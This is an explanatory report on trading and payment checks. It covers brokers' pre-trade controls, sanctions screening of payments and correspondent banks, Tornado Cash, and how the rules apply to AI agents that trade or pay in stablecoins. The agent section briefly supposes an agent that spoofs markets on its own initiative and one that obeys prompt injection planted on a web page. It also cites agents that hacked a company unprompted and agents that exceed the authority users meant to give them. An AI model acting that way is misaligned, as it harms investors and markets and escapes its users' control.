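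Avalon FA, a trading firm based in Kiev, had a master-sub account at Lek Securities, a New York broker. In a complaint brought for the New York Stock Exchange, FINRA (2017) alleged that Avalon used the account to manipulate prices between October 2010 and June 2015, and to run an unregistered brokerage. Surveillance after trading is the main response to both uses of accounts, because exchanges and FINRA can compare orders from many brokers. It can establish a pattern that no single check would reveal, but only after other investors have traded at the manipulated prices.

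### Routes through other institutions

A bank that cannot get an account in the United States can use the account of a bank that has one. Foreign banks generally make dollar payments through correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another. If a Turkish bank lets an Iranian bank use its correspondent account in New York, the New York bank may see only the Turkish bank and the front company on whose behalf it is paying.

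The Treasury described several routes of this kind in 2026:

- In August FinCEN proposed cutting off Banque Misr UAE from correspondent accounts at US banks. The U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* put the suspected payments for Iran in the billions over two and a half years.
- In September the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Golden Global Bank in Türkiye. It said the bank's founders had set it up to help Iran move oil revenue from China to Türkiye, and that the bank had knowingly offered correspondent services to Iranian institutions.
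- In October the Treasury sanctioned Iraq's International Development Bank, which it accused of giving Iran access to dollars. Iranian companies had originally established the bank, according to the Treasury statement in Newsroom America's *Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran's Shadow Banking Networks, Iraqi Bank* (2026).

These are the government's accusations, and no court had tested them when the Treasury announced them.

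On 5 October 2026 OFAC warned all foreign banks still dealing with Iran's financial sector that they could face sanctions "at any time without advance notification", as Geo News' *Foreign banks doing business with Iran face US sanctions without warning* (2026) reported. They could also face civil and criminal penalties if their Iranian business caused a US bank to violate sanctions. This second threat applies to a bank that, as BNP Paribas did, sends a US bank a payment that the US bank would have refused if it had known the facts.

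According to OFAC, the Treasury can set strict conditions on a foreign bank's US correspondent accounts or prohibit them altogether, and it publishes the names of the banks it prohibits. A New York bank can then refuse the foreign bank instead of having to identify each hidden customer. Matching the name of a known bank is far easier than detecting a front company that the bank is making payments for.

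The threat is powerful for a bank with a large lawful business in dollars, since a few Iranian customers are unlikely to be worth losing that business. It probably does little to deter a bank that exists mainly to serve Iran, as the Treasury says Golden Global Bank does. Sanctions can still close such a bank's route, but its owners have much less to lose and may open another. The succession of new targets between August and November shows that the Treasury can find and close routes, but not whether the total flow of money fell.

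This kind of liability also affects people who are not evading anything. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) points out that a lawful payment to a lawful supplier can fail because of a bank several steps away that the payer never chose. A company can screen its suppliers carefully and still not know which banks will handle its payments.

PYMNTS's *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (2026) reports that federal examiners have described how a US bank can find out whether its foreign correspondents let other institutions use their accounts. The bank relies partly on the correspondents to answer its questions honestly, but it can compare their answers with the payments that arrive.

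Money can also move mostly outside banks. An exchange house can accept cash in one country while a partner pays the recipient in another, and the two can settle what they owe each other later. A bank's payment message may never name both the original payer and the recipient. In July 2026 the U.S. Treasury said Iranian exchange houses were moving billions of dollars a year for sanctioned banks, behind layers of shell companies.

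Money services firms outside Iran can provide part of such a route. On 6 November the Treasury sanctioned eight firms in Canada that it accused of facilitating transactions with sanctioned Iranian entities, according to Al-Monitor's *US Treasury sanctions Canadian money services firms over Iran-related transactions* (2026). PYMNTS reports that many of the eight firms had dealt with sanctioned Iranian cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks can now screen for the firms' names.

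US law also makes it a crime to run a money-transmitting business without the required licence or registration. Prosecutors can use that law against the operator of an unregulated route without proving that any particular payment broke sanctions, but they still have to find an operator to charge.

### Tornado Cash and software without a gatekeeper

Tornado Cash is a group of smart contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It pools deposits from many users, which makes it hard to match withdrawals to deposits. Some people use it for ordinary privacy, such as keeping strangers from seeing their savings, while criminals use it to hide stolen money. When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, it said that North Korean state hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it.

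A stablecoin issuer can usually block an address through its smart contract. Nobody could do this with Tornado Cash's main contracts, because its developers permanently gave up the power to change them in 2020. The software had no bank or broker that could run a check, and no operator that could obey an order to stop.

Six users challenged the listing with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block only property, and the court held that contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own or control them or exclude others from using them. The court also noted that the North Korean hackers could still use the software despite the sanctions, and said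 that updating the law was up to Congress. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

The ruling prevented OFAC from treating this software as though it were a sanctioned company. It concerned only contracts that nobody can change, so it does not protect a stablecoin contract that its issuer controls. It also did not legalise dealings with North Korean hackers, who remain under sanctions whatever software they use.

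Before the court ruled, the listing had some effect because companies that handle cryptocurrency acted on it. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze the coins held at the listed Tornado Cash addresses, and many businesses stopped accepting money that had come from them. Use of the software fell but did not end. Checks of this kind can make stolen money harder to spend, because a thief who wants dollars usually has to deal with an exchange or an issuer eventually. They are less useful against someone willing to keep the money in cryptocurrency or trade with people who don't ask where it came from.

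Prosecutors also charged the people who had built the software. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted one of the developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The developer asked the judge to overturn the verdict. A prosecution like this may discourage programmers from releasing similar software, including versions with lawful uses, but it cannot add a check to software that is already running and nobody can alter.

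### A broker and its most profitable customer

A gatekeeper that earns money from the actor it checks has a reason to check less. The SEC's case over Avalon's trading at Lek Securities is about that conflict.

In a complaint filed in March 2017, the SEC accused Avalon of "layering", a form of spoofing in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. It also accused the firm of trading shares to manipulate the prices of options on them. According to a court opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation et al*, the SEC alleged that the two schemes together made more than $28 million. Another opinion in the same case puts the alleged instances at hundreds of thousands for layering and more than 600 for the options scheme.

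Lek Securities had controls against layering. According to the SEC, the firm relaxed them after Avalon, a customer, complained, and improved its technology to help Avalon trade. If that is right, the controls had been hindering Avalon's trading, and a complaint was enough to get them relaxed.

Lek Securities had a financial reason to agree. The SEC alleged that Avalon brought the broker more commissions, fees and rebates than any other customer between 2012 and 2016. It also alleged that one of the people who controlled Avalon had worked for Lek Securities as a registered representative without disclosing that control. The market access rule requires a broker to have direct and exclusive control of its checks, but a broker can formally meet that requirement and still loosen the checks when a valuable customer objects.

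The account of the relaxed controls comes from the SEC's complaint and the settlement, not from a jury verdict. *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, reports that a jury found in the SEC's favour against Avalon and its two principals on 12 November 2019. Lek Securities and its chief executive, Sam Lek, had settled the month before and were not on trial. The SEC said both had admitted that the trading occurred and was manipulative, while Constantine Cannon (2019), a law firm, said more broadly that they had admitted the facts alleged.

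The exchanges judged the motive more harshly. In a disciplinary document, Nasdaq (2019) stated that Lek Securities and its chief executive had aided the misconduct "knowingly or with extreme recklessness", simply because Avalon's business made the broker profitable. It added that they had done so despite numerous red flags and investigations by FINRA, the SEC and several exchanges.

Post-trade surveillance did reveal the manipulation, but slowly. The New York Stock Exchange's complaint covers nearly five years of trading, and the SEC filed its case almost two years after that period ended. A broker that wants a customer's business can keep accepting the customer's orders while an investigation is under way.

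Lek Securities paid the SEC a $1 million penalty plus $526,000 in repaid gains and interest, and its chief executive paid $420,000. Avalon and its two principals each received a $7.5 million penalty, which an appeals court upheld in June 2022, according to the SEC (2022). Their penalties totaled $22.5 million, more than eleven times what the broker and its chief executive paid the SEC. The difference may reflect who gained most from the manipulation, but only the broker could have stopped each order before it reached the market. A penalty gives a broker little reason to turn a customer away if the broker expects it to be much smaller than the customer's commissions.

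The settlement also required Lek Securities to hire an independent compliance monitor. This addresses the conflict of interest more directly than a fine does, because the monitor does not depend on any customer's commissions. A regulator could seek some of the same benefit before anything goes wrong by requiring brokers to record each control they loosen, which customer asked for the change and how much revenue that customer brings in. A broker could falsify the record, as banks falsified payment messages, but an examiner would at least know which decisions to question first.

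## What the checks achieve and what they cost

Neither precedent allows the best test of whether a mandated check works, which would be to impose it on randomly chosen firms and compare their accidents with those of other firms. The market access rule covers every US broker and sanctions law applies to every US bank, so there is no exempt group for comparison. Researchers can compare the years before and after a rule, but errors on the scale of Knight Capital's are so rare that a decade without one could be luck.

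There is also little public evidence of the checks' successes. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of a mistaken order, and the public knows this only because other parts of the order got through and led to an investigation. If London had had New York's limit, the trader would probably have seen a rejection and retyped the figure, and few people outside the firm would have heard about it. Even a full count of rejected orders would be hard to interpret, because some would be slips the trader was about to notice anyway.

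The evidence is therefore indirect. Economists have measured how the stock market changed when one check began, and supervisors have tested whether banks' filters catch the names they should. There are also some figures on how many lawful payments the filters stop.

### Share trading after November 2011

Most of the market access rule took effect on 14 July 2011, but brokers did not have to test orders against credit and capital thresholds until 30 November. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, used the later date to study how these checks affected trading. They compared October and November 2011 with the following two months for 120 US stocks, split equally among large, medium and small companies. They controlled for changes in each stock's price, volatility and trading volume, and for any steady trend.

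Market makers lose money when fast traders act on their outdated prices. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $50.01 and the price jumps on another exchange. A very fast trader can buy at $50.01 before the market maker updates the offer. Economists call this adverse selection, because the market maker trades most often when its price is wrong. Market makers recover these losses by charging everybody a little more, through a wider gap between their buying and selling prices.

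A credit check delays the fast trader's order. It probably delays the market maker's response less, because cancelling an old offer adds no financial exposure. The study's *Internet Appendix* reports that the share of trades that hit a new best quote roughly 100 to 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. It also reports that market makers on Nasdaq made more of their quote changes within three thousandths of a second of a trade elsewhere.

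The main effects on the market were:

| Measure | Change after 30 November 2011 |
|---|---|
| Number of quotes | Down about 24% |
| Number of trades | Down about 15% |
| Price impact (how far the price moves against the market maker within 15 seconds) | Down about 16% |
| Effective spread (what a trader pays relative to the middle of the market) | Down about 6% |
| Realised spread (what the market maker keeps after price impact) | No significant change |

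The last three rows compare the estimated change with the sample average. The effective spread on a $10,000 trade averaged about $6.70 and fell by about 40 cents. Market makers kept none of the gain, which Chakrabarty and colleagues take as a sign that competition led them to pass it all on to the people trading with them.

### How far to trust the result

A before-and-after comparison around 30 November 2011 can pick up the effects of other events. On that day six central banks, including the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada, made it cheaper for banks to borrow dollars, and share prices jumped. Markets were also calmer over the next two months, which tends to reduce trading costs whatever the rules are.

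The study's results hold when the model controls for an index of market-wide volatility. The same comparison a year later, around 30 November 2012, shows no significant fall in price impact, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the original fall.

The most useful test compares 80 of the medium and small US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. The number of trades fell in the US group and hardly changed in the Canadian one. A rough estimate of spreads, based on daily prices, fell by 0.26 percentage points in the US and 0.09 in Canada. Perhaps a third of the US improvement therefore came from something that affected both countries, and the new check is a good explanation for the rest.

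The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft of the study, quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), put the fall in effective spreads at 9.6%.

The study also found no fall in price impact around July 2011, when the rest of the rule took effect, or around the SEC staff's April 2014 guidance. The benefit seems to come from the credit and capital check, or from the delay it caused, so other pre-trade controls may not have the same effect.

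These results don't measure whether the checks prevented accidents, which was the reason for the rule. A rule that only slowed fast orders might have produced the same improvement without catching any errors. The study does weaken the common objection that checking every order would make trading more expensive for everyone. In this case, ordinary traders' costs fell, while some strategies that depended on speed disappeared from the market.

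### The prediction of a two-speed market

On the day the credit check took effect, Adam Afshar, head of the trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, told a New York conference that the rule could create "a two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slower. He said this could cause "significant damage" (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*).

Afshar was right that speed would matter, since the study found that the checks slowed orders and drove out some fast strategies. The study measured the whole market, so it cannot show whether brokers gained an advantage over their customers. A broker that trades for itself faces the same checks but may still have a shorter route to the exchange than a customer does. If such a gap opened, it did not outweigh the fall in trading costs over the two months the study covers.

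Afshar's prediction and the study's finding can both be partly true because they concern different people. A fast trader delayed by a few hundred microseconds may lose its business. A pension fund buying shares for the next twenty years does not notice the delay and pays slightly less.

### What brokers spend

According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025), the SEC estimates that 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year complying with the rule, at a total labour cost of about $35.8 million. It also estimates that each broker spends about $20,500 a year on hardware and software. The total is about $46 million a year, or roughly $92,000 per broker.

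In 45 minutes, Knight Capital lost ten times what the industry is estimated to spend each year on complying with the rule. Much of that money went to the traders on the other side, so the loss to society was smaller, and preventing one such accident a decade might not be enough to justify the rule's cost. The cost estimate is also probably too low. It comes from a notice about record-keeping, and $20,500 would cover little of the work at a large broker with dozens of trading systems. It also leaves out the profits lost by firms whose strategies stopped working.

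Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be modest for an industry of this size. Checking an order against a numerical limit is cheap once the software exists. Screening payments costs more because people have to review what the software flags.

### How many listed names the filters catch

Supervisors usually test filters with some exact copies of listed names and some altered versions.

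The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) tested sanctions screening at 30 institutions in 2020. Its *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) omits their results but gives the global benchmarks used for comparison. When screening customers, the benchmark system detected about 97% of names copied exactly from sanctions lists and 91% of altered ones. For payments, it detected about 96% and 92%. It therefore missed about one in 30 exact copies, which should be the easiest names to detect.

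The Dutch central bank (DNB) tested 31 banks and payment institutions after the sanctions on Russia. Two-thirds performed satisfactorily, but the other third's systems missed too many listed names and payments (DNB, 2023).

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) gives the latest British results. In its tests, 90% of alerts correctly identified the listed party when the name was an exact copy, and 75% did so when the spelling varied slightly. These are shares of alerts, so they do not measure how many listed names produced no alert. The FCA also found basic faults. Some systems ignored one-word names or names containing a digit, some could not handle long names, and in some a title such as "Dr" lowered the match score enough to prevent an alert.

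The tests measure how well a filter recognises the listed names it is given. They cannot show how often listed people appear in real payments under their own names, and they do not cover customers who use front companies.

### Whether language models do better

Allen and Hatfield (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested whether large language models could improve on the character-counting methods that most filters use. For *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System*, they paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an exact copy, a plausible variation, a similar name or address that belonged to someone else, and something unrelated, making 2,756 pairs. For example, "NPC International" should match "N.P.C. Int'l" but not "NVC International".

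Eight models from four developers scored each pair from 0 to 100, as did several conventional "fuzzy matching" methods. Across match thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced on average 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and detected 11% more true matches. The four smaller models detected as many matches and cut false positives by 80%.

The gain in detection depends on how good the older software is. On raw text, the larger models detected 40% more matches than the average conventional method. Standardising abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "St" reduced that lead to about 17%, but hardly changed the reduction in false positives.

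The choice of threshold also mattered much less for the language models, which gave most pairs a score close to 0 or close to 100. Conventional methods gave similar scores to true variations and misleading ones, so a higher threshold removed false alarms but also lost many true matches.

The language models were slow. The larger ones took three minutes on average to compare 400 pairs, while the conventional methods took seven thousandths of a second. A larger model would need two and a half hours to compare one payment with a list of 20,000 names. Allen and Hatfield therefore proposed a cascade in which conventional software settles the obvious cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model. This cut the average time by 45% without reducing accuracy, and using the fastest models halved the remaining time.

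The test was easier than real screening in some ways. It contained no names of individuals and covered ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, although Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Persian names are the most common on OFAC's lists. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas true matches among real payments are extremely rare. If the 92% reduction carried over to the earlier example of a million payments, false alerts would fall from about 10,000 to 800 but still outnumber true ones by about 80 to 1. However, all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

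### Lawful payments that filters stop

The clearest figures on over-blocking come from euro instant payments, which go through too quickly for anyone to review an alert. The European Commission's *Instant Payments* (2022) states that sanctions screening led banks to reject as many as 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, and that 99.8% of those rejections were wrong because the payment did not involve a listed party.

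The 9.4% rejection rate is probably near the top of the range. The European Payments Council's *European Commission's proposal for a regulation on instant payments* attributes a rate of about 9% to "some" payment providers, so others may have rejected fewer. Slower payments should also be rejected less often, because a reviewer can release most false matches, but the review delays them. In the FCA's 2026 findings, fewer than half of firms resolved payment alerts within one working day on average, and about a fifth took three to five days.

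A false match at one business can affect how other businesses treat a person. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after a credit report from the credit bureau TransUnion marked him as a potential match for OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. More than 8,000 people with similar alerts joined the resulting lawsuit. This kind of matching most burdens people whose names are common in the communities that sanctions target.

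Aid organisations have a different problem, because the places that most need aid are often under sanctions. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), the Charity & Security Network, which represents such groups, reported that about two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint. Many groups said they carried cash when they could not send money in time, which is more dangerous for their staff and harder for governments to trace.

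Banks can also avoid alerts by refusing a whole class of customer, a practice called de-risking. The U.S. Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) lists small money-transfer firms, nonprofits in high-risk places and foreign banks with little U.S. business as the customers most often affected. It identifies profitability as the main cause. Sanctions screening contributes because each additional alert makes a marginal customer less profitable, but money-laundering rules and the small fees these customers pay also limit profits.

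### Why banks prefer false alarms

A bank's choice of threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs the bank. Suppose a missed match would cost it $100,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. Wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank $20 in staff time and lost goodwill, and costs the customer $500. If *p* is the chance that the payment involves a listed party, the bank does better by refusing whenever

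*p* × $100,000 > (1 − *p*) × $20,

which is true for any chance above about 1 in 5,000. If the bank also had to bear the customer's $500 loss, it would refuse only when the chance was above about 1 in 190. It therefore refuses every payment between those two levels for its own protection, although a bank that paid for both kinds of mistake would let them through.

US law reinforces the imbalance. OFAC can penalise a bank for a missed match under strict liability, while the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects people from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with it. A customer whose payment a bank wrongly blocks will therefore struggle to win compensation.

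The penalty may be smaller than the harm a forbidden payment does, and then even a very cautious bank may not be cautious enough. A bank that prefers false alarms is too cautious only if the penalty exceeds that harm, or if the bank ignores serious harm that false alarms do to its customers. The second condition seems common, because a filter treats a payment for medicine the same as a payment for a garden ornament.

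Banks also make mistakes that incentives don't explain. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of sanctions systems and controls* (2023) describes an earlier FCA review that found some systems too sensitive and others not sensitive enough. The earlier review also found that some systems produced no alert for names on the official British list. Firms that fear penalties still buy software they don't understand and don't adjust its settings.

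A stricter filter can also cause misses if it produces too many false alarms. The CBUAE found that some institutions had pursued high detection without regard to the number of alerts, and backlogs had built up. It warned that staff faced with so many false matches might overlook a true one.

### How regulators have responded

The European Union replaced the check on each instant payment with daily screening of customers, an approach that payment providers in several member states had tried before the Commission proposed it. Providers must now report what share of transactions they reject because of EU sanctions. In April 2026 the European Banking Authority set common rules for how national authorities pass those figures on (EBA, 2026). Regular data on refusals should show whether over-blocking has fallen, although a refusal rate alone does not distinguish wrongful refusals from correct ones.

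The United States has mostly changed what is lawful. In December 2022 OFAC issued broad licences for humanitarian work across many of its sanctions programmes. These remove the legal risk from many aid payments, but a filter that searches for a country or a name will still flag them. Someone at the bank then has to check that a licence applies, and a cautious bank may decide that this is too much work for one small charity.

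The CBUAE lets institutions favour detection if they employ enough people to handle the alerts properly, so the institution at least pays for its own caution. TransUnion's case suggests a stronger remedy. Consumer credit law required the company to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses to seek damages. A similar duty on banks would give them a reason to compare dates of birth before refusing a payment, though when the evidence was unclear it would expose them to lawsuits whether they refused the payment or allowed it.

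### Stopping payments and changing behaviour

Whether a filter stops payments to listed parties is a separate question from whether sanctions achieve their purpose. A government could lose access to every foreign bank and still continue the policy that led to the sanctions. It could also give up that policy because of a trade embargo, even while its banks were evading the filters.

Real results are harder to interpret than test scores. Among the firms that told the FCA they screened, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. Listed people may be avoiding these firms because they expect to be caught, which would be a success for screening, but they may also be getting through unnoticed or may never have wanted an account there. Still, the system as a whole is holding a great deal of money. UK firms reported £37 billion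 of frozen assets for 2024–25, up from £24.4 billion a year earlier.

Researchers have long disputed whether sanctions themselves work. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes among 115 uses of sanctions. Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), accepted only five of them, mainly because military force or some other cause better explained the rest. Most of those cases predate automated payment screening, so neither count is much help in judging the filters.

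## AI agents that trade and pay under the existing rules

Brokers and banks built their checks for orders and payments sent by people, or by software that people had programmed in detail. AI agents now send orders and payments too. Every order to a US exchange still goes through a broker, so an agent's trades face the same pre-trade controls as anyone else's. But an agent can pay in stablecoins without a bank, and sometimes without any company screening the payment first.

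### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood, a US broker whose customers are mainly small investors, opened its trading system to AI agents on 27 May 2026. It announced a credit card for agents at the same time (Robinhood, 2026).

A Robinhood customer chooses another company's agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and connects it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services. Robinhood gives the agent a list of actions it can request. In June these included looking up a price, placing an order and cancelling an order, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. Agents could then trade only shares and could not bet on a price falling.

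The agent can trade only in a separate account, so customers can limit their losses by limiting the money they put there. But Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that a connected agent can see all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders.

Customers can review each trade in advance or tell the agent to trade without asking. If Robinhood holds each order until the customer approves it, the review is a system-level safeguard and works even when the agent is faulty, whereas a model-level safeguard relies on the agent to stop and ask, which a faulty agent might not do. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, a later page that also covers the company's own agents, lists trade approvals as "turned on by default". Neither kind of review is a mandated check, because a person does the testing.

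Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade the agent places, and the company does not accept responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. It warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and may be hard to stop in real time. IG Group and eToro also let outside agents operate customers' accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*.

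### What the broker still has to check

Robinhood and its customers can agree by contract on who bears a loss, but no contract can release a broker from the market access rule. The rule covers computer-generated orders, including those from an AI agent. If Robinhood passes such an order to another broker, the broker that sends it to the exchange must run the checks. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that the SEC and FINRA both treat firms' obligations as "technology-neutral".

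The rule can apply regardless of who or what wrote an order because its checks use only facts about the order and the account. Suppose a customer puts $2,000 into an agentic account and tells the agent to buy $100 of a particular stock whenever its price falls 2% in a day. The agent misreads an old price and sends the same order every second. A check for duplicate orders could stop it after a few copies. If that check failed and the account could not borrow, the money would run out after 20 purchases.

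Now suppose the agent acts on a false rumour and spends the whole $2,000 on shares in a nearly worthless company. It sends one small order at the market price, which passes every check. The market access rule protects the market and the broker's finances, but it doesn't require the broker to check whether a purchase is sensible.

The rule also limits trading to approved people and accounts, but the broker approves the customer, not the model. An outsider might plant instructions on a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). If the agent obeyed them, its orders would still come from an approved account.

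Robinhood lets agents simulate an order and receive warnings before placing it. An agent would presumably read every warning on a list like the one Citigroup's trader dismissed. But Robinhood lists the simulation and the order as separate actions, and a warning has no effect unless the agent acts on it.

### Whether the agent gives investment advice

A customer who sets a precise rule, such as the $100 purchases above, makes the investment decision, but one who asks for a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers leaves the choice of companies to the agent. The agent is then doing something close to the work of an investment adviser, which generally has to register and has a duty to act in its clients' interest.

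Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, say it is unsettled whether an AI agent that trades gives "investment advice" under the Investment Advisers Act. If it does, the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers. They think the SEC may decide this through individual enforcement cases, which could take years.

In auto-trading, which does not depend on AI, a third party sends trading instructions straight to an investor's brokerage account. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns investors about companies that do this without registering. A developer whose general-purpose model can also trade may argue that it sells software and that the customer chose how to use it. That argument is stronger if the customer, rather than the agent, wrote the trading strategy.

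Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to an ordinary investor must act in that investor's best interest. If a third party's agent picks the shares, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. The customer might then get a portfolio chosen by software, with no one owing the duties that usually come with advice.

### Spoofing without a person who intended it

The offence of spoofing requires intent to cancel, and a customer who tells an agent to spoof has that intent. But an agent told only to make a profit might discover, without the customer knowing or the developer planning it, that it can sell at a better price after placing and cancelling large bids.

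The Husch Blackwell lawyers note that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but they doubt that those cases settle what happens when a system places and withdraws orders by its own logic. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements apply to AI but did not explain how to prove intent. Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, raises the same problem in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, written after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. He asks what could replace "scienter", the legal term for a guilty state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime.

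The gap is probably narrower than the example suggests. One of the CFTC's manipulation rules covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. If a broker showed the customer the pattern of cancelled bids and the customer kept the agent running, a prosecutor could cite that decision as evidence. A broker can also disconnect an agent without proving anyone's intent. But both responses depend on surveillance after the trades.

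### Many agents making the same trade

Suppose 100,000 customers each have $2,000 of shares in one company, and their agents all sell in response to the same headline. Together the agents send $200 million of sell orders, but each $2,000 order can pass its broker's checks because a credit threshold applies to a single customer. If the customers use several brokers, no broker can add up the total.

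Agents could behave alike because many of them run on a few models with similar training. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) compares this with the crash of 1987, which automated hedging made worse, and with August 2007, when many computer-driven funds sold at once. Those episodes involved large institutions, whereas agentic accounts would need far more money to move a big company's share price, though not a small company's. Agents should also behave less alike when customers give them different instructions.

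Tighter limits on each account would solve the problem only if they were so low that agents could barely trade. Trading pauses work better because they depend on the share's price, regardless of who is selling, but they start only after the price has moved.

### What Congress asked and what regulators have said

On 23 June 2026, eight House Democrats led by Reps. Foster and Sherman sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading (Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). They asked whether the SEC had required safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits, approval procedures and transaction logs. They also asked whether choosing an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, when a developer would have to register, and whether the SEC had studied herding and prompt injection.

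The letter requested answers by 31 July. As of 13 August, the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply. It notes that the signers belong to the minority party and cannot compel the SEC to respond, and that agencies often answer such letters late or privately.

In May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). elmerdata.ai objects that this answers only the easy case, in which the broker supplies the agent. In Robinhood's arrangement, the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent, and the customer connects them, so it is unclear who "deployed" the tool. The objection is persuasive for advice and losses, but it matters much less for pre-trade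 controls, because the broker sending the order must run them regardless of who deployed the agent.

In October an SEC director told investment advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its December 2025 oversight report, which also repeated that firms remain responsible for compliance when they use AI (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). In January it asked its members for feedback. Its concerns include agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that badly designed rewards could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets.

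The CFTC is at an earlier stage. In September, CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technology. A panel on 28 October was to discuss whether and how the agency's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for someone, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that CFTC chairman Michael Selig has promised a "grounded" approach that also considers the risks.

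### One payment from instruction to settlement

When an agent pays by card, the payment goes through banks that already screen payments, but a stablecoin payment may not. One way to make stablecoin payments is x402, a protocol developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and named after the rarely used web status code 402, "payment required". With x402, a program can pay for a web page or a piece of data without opening an account or entering a card number.

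Suppose Fenn Imports, an invented US furniture company, wants the cheapest shipping route from the Black Sea. A typical x402 payment would work like this:

1. Fenn gives its agent the task and a wallet of stablecoins, with a spending limit of $20 a day.
2. The agent asks a website for freight prices. The site returns code 402, a price of 30 cents and the blockchain address to pay.
3. The agent has the wallet sign a message authorising a transfer of 30 cents to that address.
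4. The agent repeats its request with the signed message attached.
5. The website forwards the message to a payment service, called a facilitator. The facilitator confirms that the signature is valid and the wallet has enough money, then submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The stablecoin's smart contract moves the 30 cents, unless the issuer has frozen one of the addresses. The website then sends the prices.

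All this can take a few seconds, and neither Fenn nor the facilitator can reverse the transfer afterwards. Fenn's last good chance to stop the transfer is before step 3, because the website can use the signed message as soon as it arrives.

The website belongs to Alder Shipping, the invented company that is blocked because a listed businessman indirectly owns enough of it. Fenn has therefore made a forbidden payment, although nobody there has heard of Alder.

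### Why Fenn is liable

Civil liability under sanctions law is strict, which avoids the difficulty with intent that spoofing law has. OFAC does not need to show that anyone knew Alder was blocked. The agent has no legal personality, so the purchase, made with Fenn's money, was Fenn's.

In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (July 2026), Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, predict that the authorities will ask who controlled the payment, who had information about its risks and who benefited. They expect the authorities to look first to the company that deployed the agent if it funded the wallet, set the goal or the spending limits, or benefited from the payment. Fenn did all of these things. The prediction follows closely from how strict liability treats any other payment, and the lawyers say companies should prepare "before the first enforcement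 action".

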